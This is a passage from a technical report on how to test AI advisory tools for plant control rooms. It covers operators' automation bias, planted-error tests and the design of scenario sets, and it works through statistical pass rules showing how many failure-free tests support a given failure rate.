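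Checking a tool less closely can be sensible. In Schuler's experiments, participants searched images for threats with an imperfect aid while also doing a tracking task. They accepted some loss of accuracy in the search to give more attention to the tracking. A control-room operator also has to divide his attention during an upset, and checking a tool that is nearly always right may seem a poor use of that attention.

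Less checking by operators can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose the gas plant's supplier halves the tool's failure rate from 2% to 1%, and operators respond by checking less, so that *h* rises from 0.3 to 0.7. They would act on wrong advice in 0.7% of upsets instead of 0.6%, and the better tool would cause slightly more accidents. These figures are invented, but they show why a value of *h* measured on an early, unreliable prototype is likely to be too low for the finished product.

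Operators will not learn to check from experience on the job either. If five crews share the gas plant's 10 upsets a year equally, each crew will see two. With a failure rate of 1%, a crew would get wrong advice about once in 50 years, so most operators would retire without seeing the tool make a mistake. Stein reports that training with deliberate failures reduces automation bias more than warning people that failures are possible, but does not remove it.

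False warnings have the opposite effect, because operators learn to ignore the tool. Only about 10% of warnings from the hourly function described earlier would be real. If operators came to act on one warning in three, a function that detected 99% of upsets would lead to action in only 33% of upsets. According to Rein and colleagues, controllers had already complained of too many false alerts from the Conflict Probe, and there was concern that showing the alerts on the main radar display would distract controllers from the traffic.

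One experiment suggests that giving false warnings can do more harm than failing to warn of a real problem. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave students in a flight simulator one of two aids, both right 60% of the time. One detected every problem but gave false warnings in 80% of the cases without a problem. The other gave no false warnings but missed 80% of the problems. With the first aid, performance on the measured tasks fell by more than two standard deviations, a very large effect. With the second, the results were mixed and not statistically significant.

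Rovira and Parasuraman (2010) found a different result with certified air traffic controllers. An aid that missed a third of conflicts made almost no difference to their performance, while an aid that detected every conflict moderately improved it, even though a quarter of its alerts were false. That share is small compared with the 90% for the gas plant's hourly function, and controllers probably tolerate a few false alerts if the rest are useful. Across all the experiments, Rein and colleagues found no dependable relationship between the false-alarm rate and performance, so a plant cannot calculate the effect from the rate alone.

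### Human reliability analysis

For decades, safety engineers have estimated the probability of human mistakes with methods called human reliability analysis. An analyst can adapt these methods to AI advice, though most were not written for it. SPAR-H, a US method from 2005, starts with a probability of 0.01 that a person makes a wrong diagnosis. The analyst multiplies this by factors for conditions such as stress, the time available and the quality of the displays. The factor for a missing or misleading display is 50. An analyst who treats wrong advice as a misleading display would get a value of 0.5 for *h*, which would lower the tool's limit to about 0.67%.

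Another older method, THERP, estimates how much a second checker helps. If the first person fails with probability *N* and the second is highly dependent on the first, the second fails with probability (1 + *N*)/2 once the first has failed. With *N* at 0.3, the second operator would miss 65% of the errors that the first had missed. Together they would follow wrong advice about 20% of the time, more than twice the 9% expected if their checks were independent.

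IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US nuclear regulator, divides a task into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. A wrong diagnosis from the tool would mainly affect the understanding stage. The analyst must then judge how much conditions such as workload or poor information raise the chance of failure.

The main objection is that these numbers depend on judgement. Amazu and colleagues criticise traditional methods for needing expert assessment and providing no objective data about the particular context. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, add that the early methods were written for control rooms with analogue instruments and that later ones have been slow to adapt to digital displays. The SPAR-H factor of 50, for instance, is the same whether the wrong advice is a crude error or a fluent, plausible paragraph. The factor is a reasonable starting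 assumption, but results from an experiment with the actual tool should replace it.

Human reliability analysis has better evidence about time, which testers can measure directly. According to Xiao and colleagues, NRC guidance treats the time an operator needs as lognormal, a skewed distribution with a long tail of slow cases, and recommends a spread of 0.28 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose an operator typically needs 8 minutes to read the advice, check it briefly and carry out the procedure, and has 12 minutes. He will be late about 7% of the time. If a more thorough check raises the typical time to 10 minutes, he will be late about 26% of the time. He would run that higher risk in every such upset, although the advice is wrong in only 1 upset in 100.

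Xiao and colleagues want to build this kind of analysis into the tool. Their prototype, NuHF-Claw, combines an AI assistant for nuclear control rooms with a running estimate of how likely the operator is to make a mistake. To produce the estimate, NuHF-Claw matches the written procedure to the buttons and displays on the screen, simulates how long the operator will take, and uses a language model to assess working conditions. If the estimated risk is low, the assistant may give minor help with finding the right screen. If the risk is too high, it can only suggest and explain actions, which the operator has to approve.

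The evidence for the prototype is thin. The researchers tested it on a reactor simulator with three graduate students, although their paper later mentions six participants. The part that judges working conditions takes up to 150 seconds, more than half of the 4 minutes the gas plant's tool has to give advice in the earlier leak example. The safeguard also depends on the operator's approval when the software estimates that he is most likely to make a mistake. If he approves wrong advice 9 times in 10, the approval step adds little protection.

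### The planted-error test

The direct way to measure *h* is to give operators wrong advice in a simulator and count how often they follow it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues used a suitable design in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They let people work with a correctly functioning aid many times before it failed, then compared the effects of incorrect advice and missing advice at that first failure.

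The first failure matters because people adapt quickly. Participants in Schuler's experiments adjusted their behaviour from one trial to the next, so an operator who has just caught the tool in an error will probably check the next few answers more carefully than he would at work. If a quarter of the advice in a session is wrong, the measured value of *h* will be too low for a tool that is wrong once in 100 upsets. A more realistic test has these steps:

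1. Use the tool's real errors in their real proportions, because invented errors tend to be too obvious.
2. Ask process engineers to confirm, for each error, what the right action is and which other displays would show the operator that the advice is wrong.
3. Tell operators that the tool can make mistakes, as they would know at work, but not that a particular session contains one.
4. Run several sessions with correct advice, then plant one error. The instructor should not know which session contains it, so that he cannot give it away.
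5. Record whether the operator follows the advice, rejects it and acts correctly, rejects it and acts wrongly, or notices the error too late to prevent the dangerous state.
6. Explain the error to the operator afterwards, and wait several months before testing the same person again.

For the gas plant, an error that the operator notices too late should count as followed. The sessions with correct advice give the value of *r*. A separate set of sessions without the tool shows how often operators act wrongly on their own, and that rate replaces the assumed 5%.

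The simulated shift should also include the operator's other work, such as phone calls and routine adjustments, since people check less when they are busy. If two operators normally handle an upset together, the plant should test them as a pair and count one result for the pair.

Some of the planted errors should come from faulty data. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) uses experiments, plant experience and failure reports to examine how faults in digital instruments and displays affect operators. In 2020 the regulator added the resulting guidance on how displays should help staff detect and manage such faults to its guidelines for control-room displays. An operator who easily catches a reasoning error might have no way to catch one that comes from a sensor his own screen also relies on, so the plant should report the results for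 the two kinds of error separately.

Since each operator can have only one first failure, the number of operators limits the precision of the test. Suppose the gas plant tests 30 operators, some of them borrowed from similar plants, and 9 follow the planted advice. That is a rate of 0.3, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.49. If the owners use the upper end, the tool's limit is about 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 90.

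## Building the set of test scenarios

The planted-error test measures the operators' performance. Testers need far more upsets than the gas plant's 10 a year to measure how often the tool itself is wrong, so they have to simulate upsets that match the real ones in kind, frequency and severity.

### From operational profile to scenarios

Testers first divide the operational profile into scenario classes, groups of test situations of the same kind and similar severity. They draw the scenarios from the alarm log and maintenance records, which show what has happened at the plant, and from the design hazard analysis, which lists faults that could happen but have not yet. They also ask operators, who often remember unusual cases that nobody wrote down.

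A Norwegian method for reviewing control rooms can help testers collect those cases. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) describes meetings in which operators, designers and managers work through key scenarios to find out how people really do the job, rather than how the procedures describe it. The method covers start-up, maintenance, disturbances and shutdown as well as normal operation. It helps testers find classes of scenario, but they still need other evidence for how often each class occurs.

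Johnsen and colleagues also suggest using language models to draft scenarios and explore unusual cases, as long as people check the output. They report that this made the analysis faster and better in pilot tests. But if the advisory tool runs on the same model, the drafts may leave out the faults that the model has the least information about.

Suppose the gas plant's testers settle on five classes and plan 300 scenarios. (The next section deals with how many they need.)

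| Scenario class | Upsets a year | Share | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor trip | 4 | 40% | 120 |
| Failed instrument | 3 | 30% | 90 |
| Loss of cooling | 1.5 | 15% | 45 |
| Dip in the power supply | 1.4 | 14% | 42 |
| Leaking valve that looks like an instrument fault | 0.1 | 1% | 3 |

The tool's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in each class, weighted by the class's share of real upsets. If the tool is wrong in 40% of valve leaks and 0.5% of all other upsets, its overall rate is 0.9%, which is within the limit of 1.1%. A test without valve leaks would give 0.5%, and a test with 60 scenarios from each class would give 8.4%. Testers can still run extra scenarios from a rare or severe class if they then weight each class's results by its real share.

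The frequencies of rare classes are hard to estimate. A fault that occurs once a decade on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in ten years of records. Even if the records contain no valve leaks, the true frequency could be as high as 0.3 a year at 95% confidence. At that frequency, the same tool would have an overall failure rate of 1.7%, which exceeds the limit. Testers should repeat the calculation with the highest plausible frequency, or combine their records with those of similar plants.

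Within each class, a random number generator should choose the details, such as the size of the leak, the plant's throughput, the weather and any unrelated alarms already on the screen. A person choosing them by hand will probably pick typical values, which the tool is most likely to have learned. Some details depend on each other. If cold weather raises the demand for gas and freezes instrument lines, a generator that draws throughput and instrument faults separately will produce too few upsets that combine high throughput with instrument faults.

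### Shortcuts that distort the result

A test set built from incident reports uses real events but contains few of the ordinary upsets that make up most of the tool's work, because investigators mostly write reports about serious events. The plant has also usually fixed the causes of those events. A language model may have seen a published investigation report during training, in which case it can name the cause without analysing the readings.

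Test cases taken from the training data are even less reliable. An upset that lasts an hour produces 60 one-minute records. If the developer divides these at random between training and testing, nearly every test record has a close copy in the training data, and the tool can score well just by matching the two. All the records of an upset should go in the same set. Keeping back a whole year of records, or all the records from one plant, for testing makes the test harder and more realistic.

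A third shortcut is to test only the faults that the simulator reproduces well, typically a single sudden fault that starts from steady, full production. Slow faults, drifting sensors and two faults at once take more work to simulate, but operators are most likely to need advice during these upsets.

The developer should not see the scenarios before the test. The independent testers should write them and run them on their own computers. If a supplier hosts the tool's language model, every test question goes to the supplier's servers, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping the questions or using them for training.

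Once the developer has seen which scenarios the tool failed, that set can no longer serve as an acceptance test, because the developer could correct those answers without improving the tool's performance at the plant. The old scenarios are still useful for checking that an update has not brought back earlier errors.

### Brookhaven's nuclear method

A nuclear plant's risk model already lists the ways things can go wrong, with a frequency for each. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, used such a model to test a digital system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system monitors an experimental cooling loop and must trigger a reactor shutdown when the loop's pressure, temperature or flow crosses a limit. It is conventional software that acts without an operator, but much of the method would also suit an advisory tool.

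The team, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, worked in five steps:

1. They took from the risk model 200 combinations of component failures that could disturb the loop enough to require a shutdown.
2. They drew from this list 10,000 times, in proportion to how often each combination occurs.
3. They chose the details of each failure at random. A flow valve, for example, took between 15 and 45 seconds to close.
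4. They used RELAP5, a program that calculates how water and steam behave in a reactor, to simulate the resulting temperatures, pressures and flows.
5. They converted the simulated readings into electrical signals, fed them to the control system's real hardware and software, and recorded when it sent the shutdown signal.

The first run produced 964 early signals and 27 late ones. In one test the system seemed to send no signal, but the team could not reproduce this in 100 repeats and attributed it to the test equipment. They then removed the noise they had added to the readings, calibrated the equipment more accurately and reran all 10,000 scenarios. This time 9,939 signals came within the expected time, 45 late and 16 early.

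Chu and colleagues traced these 61 cases to small inaccuracies in the hardware that passes signals between the test computer and the control system. They counted no system failures and estimated the software's probability of failure on demand at about 1 in 10,000. Counting the 45 late signals as failures would have raised the estimate to about 1 in 220, which is 46 times as high.

Their decision is defensible because their time limit was stricter than the system's design requirements. But they made it after seeing the results. Some of the inaccurate hardware was also part of the control system, so it could cause the same delays in the reactor. The criterion for an acceptance test should specify beforehand whether such errors count.

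Chu and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. They assumed that the reactor was always at full power, and they treated a pump stopping normally and a pump seizing as equally likely, although the first happens much more often. The RELAP5 model also lacked parts of the plant. For example, when the pressure heaters failed in the risk model, the team simulated a pipe break instead, because that also lowers the pressure.

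Substituting a pipe break for a heater fault may be acceptable when testing a system that only has to detect low pressure. But it would invalidate a test of fault diagnosis, because the tool would receive the readings of a pipe break and be marked wrong for not diagnosing a heater fault.

The team also left out scenarios that would take more than 30 minutes to reach a shutdown limit because it assumed operators would have dealt with them by then, but these slow scenarios are the most important ones for testing an advisory tool.

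### Encounter models and ACAS X

Airliners carry equipment that warns pilots of an imminent collision and recommends a climb or descent, which the pilot then carries out. The current system is TCAS, and ACAS X is its successor. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that engineers have tested such systems since the 1980s on simulated encounters based on radar data.

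The simulations rely on an encounter model, which describes statistically how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. To build the models in use before ACAS X, engineers searched nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States for encounters and recorded variables such as speed and altitude. They then fitted two Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another. One gives the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and the other gives the changes from moment to moment. The networks preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. Testers can generate as many new encounters from them as they want.

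One model covers aircraft guided by air traffic control and generates both flight paths together, because a controller's instructions link them. Another covers pilots flying by sight without such guidance and generates each path independently. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes further models for hovering aircraft, in which the intruder may be loitering, passing through, landing or taking off. A plant could similarly build one model for each scenario class.

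Aircraft collision-avoidance systems have been tested on far more simulated encounters than any control-room tool. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) used 500,000 to compare two versions of TCAS, and NASA slides on the helicopter version of ACAS X list two sets, one of about 3.5 million encounters and one of about 7 million.

Testers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found a risk ratio of 1.59% for the newer TCAS version and 1.61% for the older one when both aircraft follow the advice, so either version removes about 98% of the risk. Testers don't have to decide which recommendation was correct, because the simulation shows whether the aircraft came too close.

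These results depend on how the simulated pilots behave. Katz and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, TCAS cut the risk about 62-fold if both aircraft had it and responded, but only about 8-fold if one aircraft had it. NASA's simulated pilots wait up to 19 seconds before they first respond. A plant that simulates its operators in the same way needs measurements of how quickly they respond and how often they follow the advice.

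Engineers then check the simulations against real flights. During development of the airliner version of ACAS X, pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, and engineers used the data to correct both the simulation and the system. Nine months of ordinary flights across the United States later showed that parts of the warning and tracking software still needed changes.

A gas plant cannot work at this scale, because 10 upsets a year are far too few to fit such a model. Katz and colleagues note that engineers face the same problem with new types of aircraft and have to rely on expert knowledge. The plant's experts would have to estimate many of the relationships that aviation engineers can derive from radar data.

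### Test sets for grids and air traffic control

Grid operators can generate a large test set from the state of their network. A grid with 5,000 lines, transformers and generators has 5,000 single-outage cases at any moment, and a conventional simulation can calculate the right answer for all of them. Testers can therefore check outage-screening software against every case and count the dangerous ones it misses.

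Dangerous outages are rare, so the share of correct cases is a misleading measure. A program that always displays "no fault" could score highly while missing every dangerous outage. A better rule is to fail the software if it misses any dangerous outage. If 10 of the 5,000 cases are dangerous outages and the software has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, it would fail 9.6% of assessments.

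A complete set of single-outage cases covers only one moment and one kind of event. Testers also need to draw moments at random from different seasons, times of day and maintenance periods, since grid conditions barely change between neighbouring half-hours. Combinations of outages are a bigger problem, because the same grid has about 12.5 million possible pairs. The 2003 blackout developed through a series of line losses, which a set of single outages would not reproduce.

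In 2019, the French grid operator RTE started Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that tests longer sequences of events. Entrants submit programs that control a simulated grid in five-minute steps, and a run ends early if the grid collapses. In one part of the 2020 competition, a simulated opponent disconnected lines while the programs tried to keep the grid running. The organisers kept the final scenarios secret and ran the programs themselves, which is good practice for an acceptance test too. In 2021, the programs also had to warn a human operator when they predicted that they would lose control, and they were limited in how often they could do so.

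Competition scenarios must be hard enough to separate good entrants from bad ones, so a program's score does not estimate its failure rate on a real grid. The programs also operate the grid themselves instead of advising an operator. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project, is closer to control-room practice because it uses simulators of electricity grids, railways and air traffic to develop AI that works with human operators.

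In Project Bluebird, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the British air traffic service NATS run AI agents in a simulated copy of British airspace and judge them by the standards that trainee controllers have to meet. This gives the testers exercises and a marking scheme that experienced instructors already trust. But an agent needs many more exercises than a trainee, because it may handle a difficult exercise well and fail on a slight variation of it. People tend to fail in familiar ways, so an examiner can infer from a few exercises that a trainee will cope with similar traffic.

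Another approach is to choose critical scenarios deliberately. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) applies this approach to an AI assistant that helps controllers sequence aircraft. For each scenario, assessors rate the whole operation as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in ten areas, including safety, security and human factors. This can reveal a weakness early enough to change the design. The approach cannot give a failure rate, because assessors choose scenarios for their importance rather than in proportion to how often they occur. The framework also excludes generative AI, so it does not cover assistants built on language models.

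### Checking the simulator and the answers

Testers can use the gas plant's 50 or so recorded upsets from the past five years to check whether the simulator is realistic. They can recreate each upset in the simulator and run the tool on both the recording and the simulated copy. If the tool makes more mistakes on the recordings, the simulated upsets are probably too easy. Testers can also train a simple program to tell recordings from simulations. If it succeeds, they should find out which signals it used, because the tool could rely on the same ones. The developer must not have used these recordings to train the tool.

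In a simulated scenario, the testers know which fault they introduced, but it may be unfair to expect the tool to identify it by the time its advice is due. Four minutes after the first alarm, a small leak and a stuck valve might produce identical readings, and no tool or person could tell them apart. The panel that writes the answer key should decide which diagnoses the readings support up to the deadline. If one procedure is safe for both faults, the tool should pass by recommending it. If not, the right answer is to say that the cause is still uncertain and name the check that would settle it.

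### A framework for language models in nuclear plants

The number of methods for testing language models is growing rapidly, but few have been checked for nuclear use. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for choosing among these methods. They adapted it from GONUKE, their laboratory's guide to evaluating control rooms with operators, and presented it in July at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment.

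GAINE is a grid that covers four phases of a model's life: data, development, deployment and monitoring. In each phase, the developer asks whether the model was built correctly, whether it works as intended and how it compares with alternatives. Each question has an automated test and a human test in every phase, which makes 24 boxes. Before deployment, for example, software could run the model through test questions while operators try it on their actual tasks. A low-risk tool may need only some of the boxes.

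The most useful question in the grid for building scenario sets is whether the data represent real use. A plant using GAINE must ask this before testing the model, but the framework does not specify how to measure the answer, which scenarios to use or what score is good enough. Boring and colleagues leave the choice of methods to future guidance. Their two examples are a project to digitise the records of 52 historic research reactors and a small language model that searches regulatory documents. Neither gives advice during an upset, so the framework's value for that purpose has not yet been shown.

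### Upsets that are missing from the set

A random sample provides direct evidence of a tool's performance only on the scenario classes that the testers listed. Katz and colleagues likewise note that even very large simulations of collision avoidance do not necessarily cover every possible scenario. Mathematical proofs can cover all outcomes, but only under assumptions that may not hold in practice.

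Searching for failures can uncover some gaps. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a program that learns to vary the simulated conditions to find the most likely way the system under test could fail. A related version looks for scenarios in which a new system fails but an older one does not. The program can find some failures much sooner than random sampling would, but only those the simulator can represent. A plant should keep scenarios found this way apart from the random sample, because including them would inflate the measured failure rate.

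The plant can also estimate how much its list leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events. If 3 of the gas plant's 50 recorded upsets were the only ones of their kind, about 6% of future upsets will be of a kind not in the records. That is more than five times the tool's limit of 1.1%. Hazard analysis and the operators' memories will add some of the missing kinds, but nobody can be sure how many.

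The test should therefore include some faults that the tool's developer never prepared it for. For these, the tool passes if it reports that it cannot diagnose the upset and fails if it confidently names a familiar fault. Suppose 6% of upsets are unfamiliar and the tool wrongly gives a diagnosis for 1 in 10 of them. Those errors alone would give it a failure rate of 0.6%, more than half the tolerable rate for the plant.

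## How many tests are needed and when the tool passes

The gas plant's owners will tolerate wrong advice on up to 1% of demands, a figure that comes from their accident limit. For 95% confidence, the test needs enough scenarios that a tool with a 1% error rate would pass at most 5% of the time.

### The zero-failure rule

The simplest pass rule accepts the tool only if it makes no mistakes in *n* tests. A tool that fails on a share *p* of demands gets one randomly chosen scenario right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *C* is the confidence level, a tool at the limit may pass with probability at most 1 − *C*:

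(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest number of tests, rounded up:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For the gas plant, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005, so the testers need 299 scenarios.

| Tolerated failure rate | Tests at 90% confidence | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
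| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number of tests needed is about 3 divided by the tolerated failure rate. Making that rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

Collecting 299 cases from real upsets would take 30 years, but a simulator that takes 10 minutes per scenario can run that many in about 50 hours.

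The formula holds only if the testers draw the scenarios at random from the operational profile, the results are independent, and nobody changes the tool during the test.

### Allowing a few failures

The zero-failure rule can reject good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has only a 74% chance of passing 299 tests without a mistake. If it makes one mistake, its observed failure rate is 0.33%, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so the plant has too little evidence to accept the tool.

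Testers can fix this by running more tests and allowing a few failures. They use the binomial distribution to find the smallest number of tests, *n*, for which a tool at the limit has at most a 5% chance of failing no more than the allowed number of times. Every plan in the following table gives 95% confidence at the 1% limit.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.1% passes | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
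|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

If running many simulated scenarios is practical, the plan with 773 tests is the best of the four, because it almost never rejects a tool that is ten times better than necessary. A tool at half the limit is good enough for the plant, but the last column shows that it will probably fail under every plan in the table, so developers should aim well below the limit.

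Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate both for tests that run until a set number of failures has occurred. They fix the producer's risk at 5% and calculate how often the test would accept a system that fails ten times as often as it should. A test that stops at the first failure accepts the bad system about half the time, while one that runs until the third failure accepts it about 2% of the time.

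The plant has to choose its test plan before testing starts. If testers who planned 299 tests can extend to 473 under the one-failure rule after seeing one failure, a tool at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, lets testers check after every scenario whether they can stop. Its pass mark allows for the repeated checks, so the confidence level remains valid.

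In one version, the testers keep a running score that compares how likely the results would be from a tool with a true failure rate of 0.1% and from one at the 1% limit. The score starts at 1. A correct answer is slightly more likely from the better tool, so the testers multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A failure is ten times less likely from the better tool, so they multiply the score by 0.1. The tool passes when the score reaches 20.

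For a tool at the limit, the expected score after any number of tests is still 1, because 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. Since the score also can't fall below zero, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however often the testers check it, which meets the plant's 95% confidence target.

Under this rule, a tool passes after 332 tests with no mistakes, 587 with one, or 842 with two. If testers reject the tool at its third mistake, one with a true error rate of 0.1% passes 96% of the time and needs a little over 400 tests on average. A plan with a fixed number of tests and a similar pass rate needs 628. But testers can't know beforehand how long the sequential test will take, which complicates a contract with a simulator operator.

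### Fixing a failure and testing again

Suppose the tool gets 296 of 299 scenarios right, and the developer corrects the three errors. The corrected tool then needs to be tested on a full set of new scenarios, because a perfect score on the original set would be worthless as evidence for acceptance.

The 296 correct answers do not count as evidence for the corrected tool either. Engineers can often show that a correction to conventional software affects only one part of the program. Adelard's report for ONR explains that correcting an AI model means changing its data or training, which can alter its behaviour on every input and introduce new errors. Even changing the order of the training data can change the model significantly. Adelard therefore expects developers to repeat all the tests after each change and to guard against tuning the model to the test cases.

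Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make a similar point about ordinary software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A bad correction can make a program less reliable, and nobody can put a limit on how much less. In their view, the only way to regain confidence is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

Test data from a command and control system show how slowly repeated correction improves reliability. The estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Between those points, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later corrections remove faults that cause failures less often and take longer to find.

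Even with new scenarios for each attempt, a tool whose failure rate stays at the limit has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The plant can keep this chance within 5% by dividing the 5% risk among the attempts. If it allows 2.5% for the first attempt and 1.25% for the second, those attempts require 368 and 437 failure-free tests, respectively. The supplier should also have to disclose any earlier attempts, including those at other plants.

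### Tests that repeat one another

Testers often make a large test set by varying a small one. They might turn 30 base scenarios into 300 tests by producing 10 variants of each with different weather or plant throughput. But if the tool misdiagnoses a blocked filter in cold weather, it will probably do so in warm weather too.

A standard correction from survey statistics estimates what such a set is worth. If each base scenario has *m* variants and the correlation between results within a group is *r*, then

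effective number of tests = total number of tests / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

A correlation of 0 means that the variants fail independently, and 1 means that they all pass or all fail together. With 10 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are equivalent to 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent tests. If the tool makes no mistakes, the plant can claim a failure rate below about 5.3%, not below 1%.

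Adding more variants to each base scenario barely helps. Even with a thousand variants each, the 30 scenarios would count as no more than 60 independent tests. To match 299 independent tests with 10 variants each, the testers would need about 165 base scenarios.

The correlation is also hard to measure when a tool makes no mistakes, because there is no evidence of whether its mistakes would cluster. The safe choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count only the base scenarios. The formula is an approximation, since it describes the precision of an average rather than the chance of a perfect score.

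Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California. Under a simple model that assumes independent events, Waymo's rate of such events appeared to be falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model predicts. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the apparent improvement could have been due to chance.

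The same data show why a plant must record demands as well as failures. Waymo had the most events (224) but the fewest per mile, while Zoox had 58 events at about seven times Waymo's rate. A control room that logs only bad advice would similarly struggle to compare two tools.

A language model's average accuracy doesn't show how consistently it gets the same scenario right on repeated runs. If a model has a 95% chance of being right on each run and the runs are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 77% of the time (0.95^5). If it is always right in 95% of scenarios and always wrong in the others, it will be right five times in a row in 95% of scenarios. Both models are 95% accurate on average, which is one reason Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all of the repeated trials succeed.

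The figure the plant needs depends on how operators use the tool. If an operator asks once per upset, the plant needs the rate per run, and the testers should score one run of each scenario, choosing which run before they see the answers. If a procedure relies on five separate answers, the chance that all five are correct matters more. In both cases, 10 runs of 30 scenarios do not count as 300 tests, because the extra runs measure how much the model varies, not how it performs on scenarios the testers left out.

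### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

A 1% limit is practical to test, but much stricter limits would require too much testing. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10^10 hours on average before failing. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

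They then examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the failures found during debugging. They fitted a curve to data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% to less than 0.1% of inputs as its developers removed six bugs. According to the curve, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and the last would appear only after about 340,000 years of running time.

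Another approach is to run several independently written programs and let them vote. If three programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be tiny. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program. Pan and colleagues apply the same warning to AI, citing evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together.

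Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about software in the same year. They argued that better statistical models could not remove the limit, because it comes from a shortage of evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at SIL 4, but recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

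Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system with their flight requirement received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. They set this case aside because such systems do not usually run in real time, but the gas plant's case is similar. Without a dependable shutdown system, the plant's limit would be 1 in 30,000, which needs 89,871 failure-free tests. At 10 minutes each, ten simulators could run them in about two months.

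Marking the answers would be harder. Two graders spending 5 minutes each on every answer would need about 15,000 hours in total, or roughly nine working years. Adelard also objects that most AI tests need a person either to define the right answer or to review the output.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They agreed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but pointed out that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers are correct. If the gas plant's simulator cannot reproduce 1 in 1,000 real upsets, and the tool gets all of those wrong, its failure rate is at least 0.1% however many simulated tests it passes.

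They also said they had set no fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, although other writers had commonly credited them with one, often a PFD of 10^-4 or 10^-5. They called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. The reliability a plant can show depends on the system, the evidence the plant can collect, and how much testing is feasible.

Adelard concludes that testing cannot feasibly show that an AI system is as reliable as a safety or safety-related system normally has to be. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as the exact pressure at which an alarm should sound, and assume that the program behaves predictably between them. A trained model may have no identifiable boundaries, and it can fail far from any that it does have.

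This objection is strong against testing a few chosen points and inferring the rest, but weaker against random sampling, which doesn't require the tool to behave predictably between test cases. If strange failures make up 1% of the operational profile, 299 random draws will include at least one 95% of the time, wherever in the profile the failures occur. The profile still has to be accurate, and Adelard notes that splitting one collection of data into training and test sets will not reveal a gap that both sets share.

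### Adding evidence from before the test

The 95% confidence level describes the test, so fewer than 95% of accepted tools may be better than the limit. Suppose suppliers submit 100 tools, of which 80 have a true failure rate at the 1% limit and 20 have a rate of 0.1%. Under the zero-failure rule, about 4 of the tools at the limit and 15 of the better ones will pass, so about one in five accepted tools will be at the limit.

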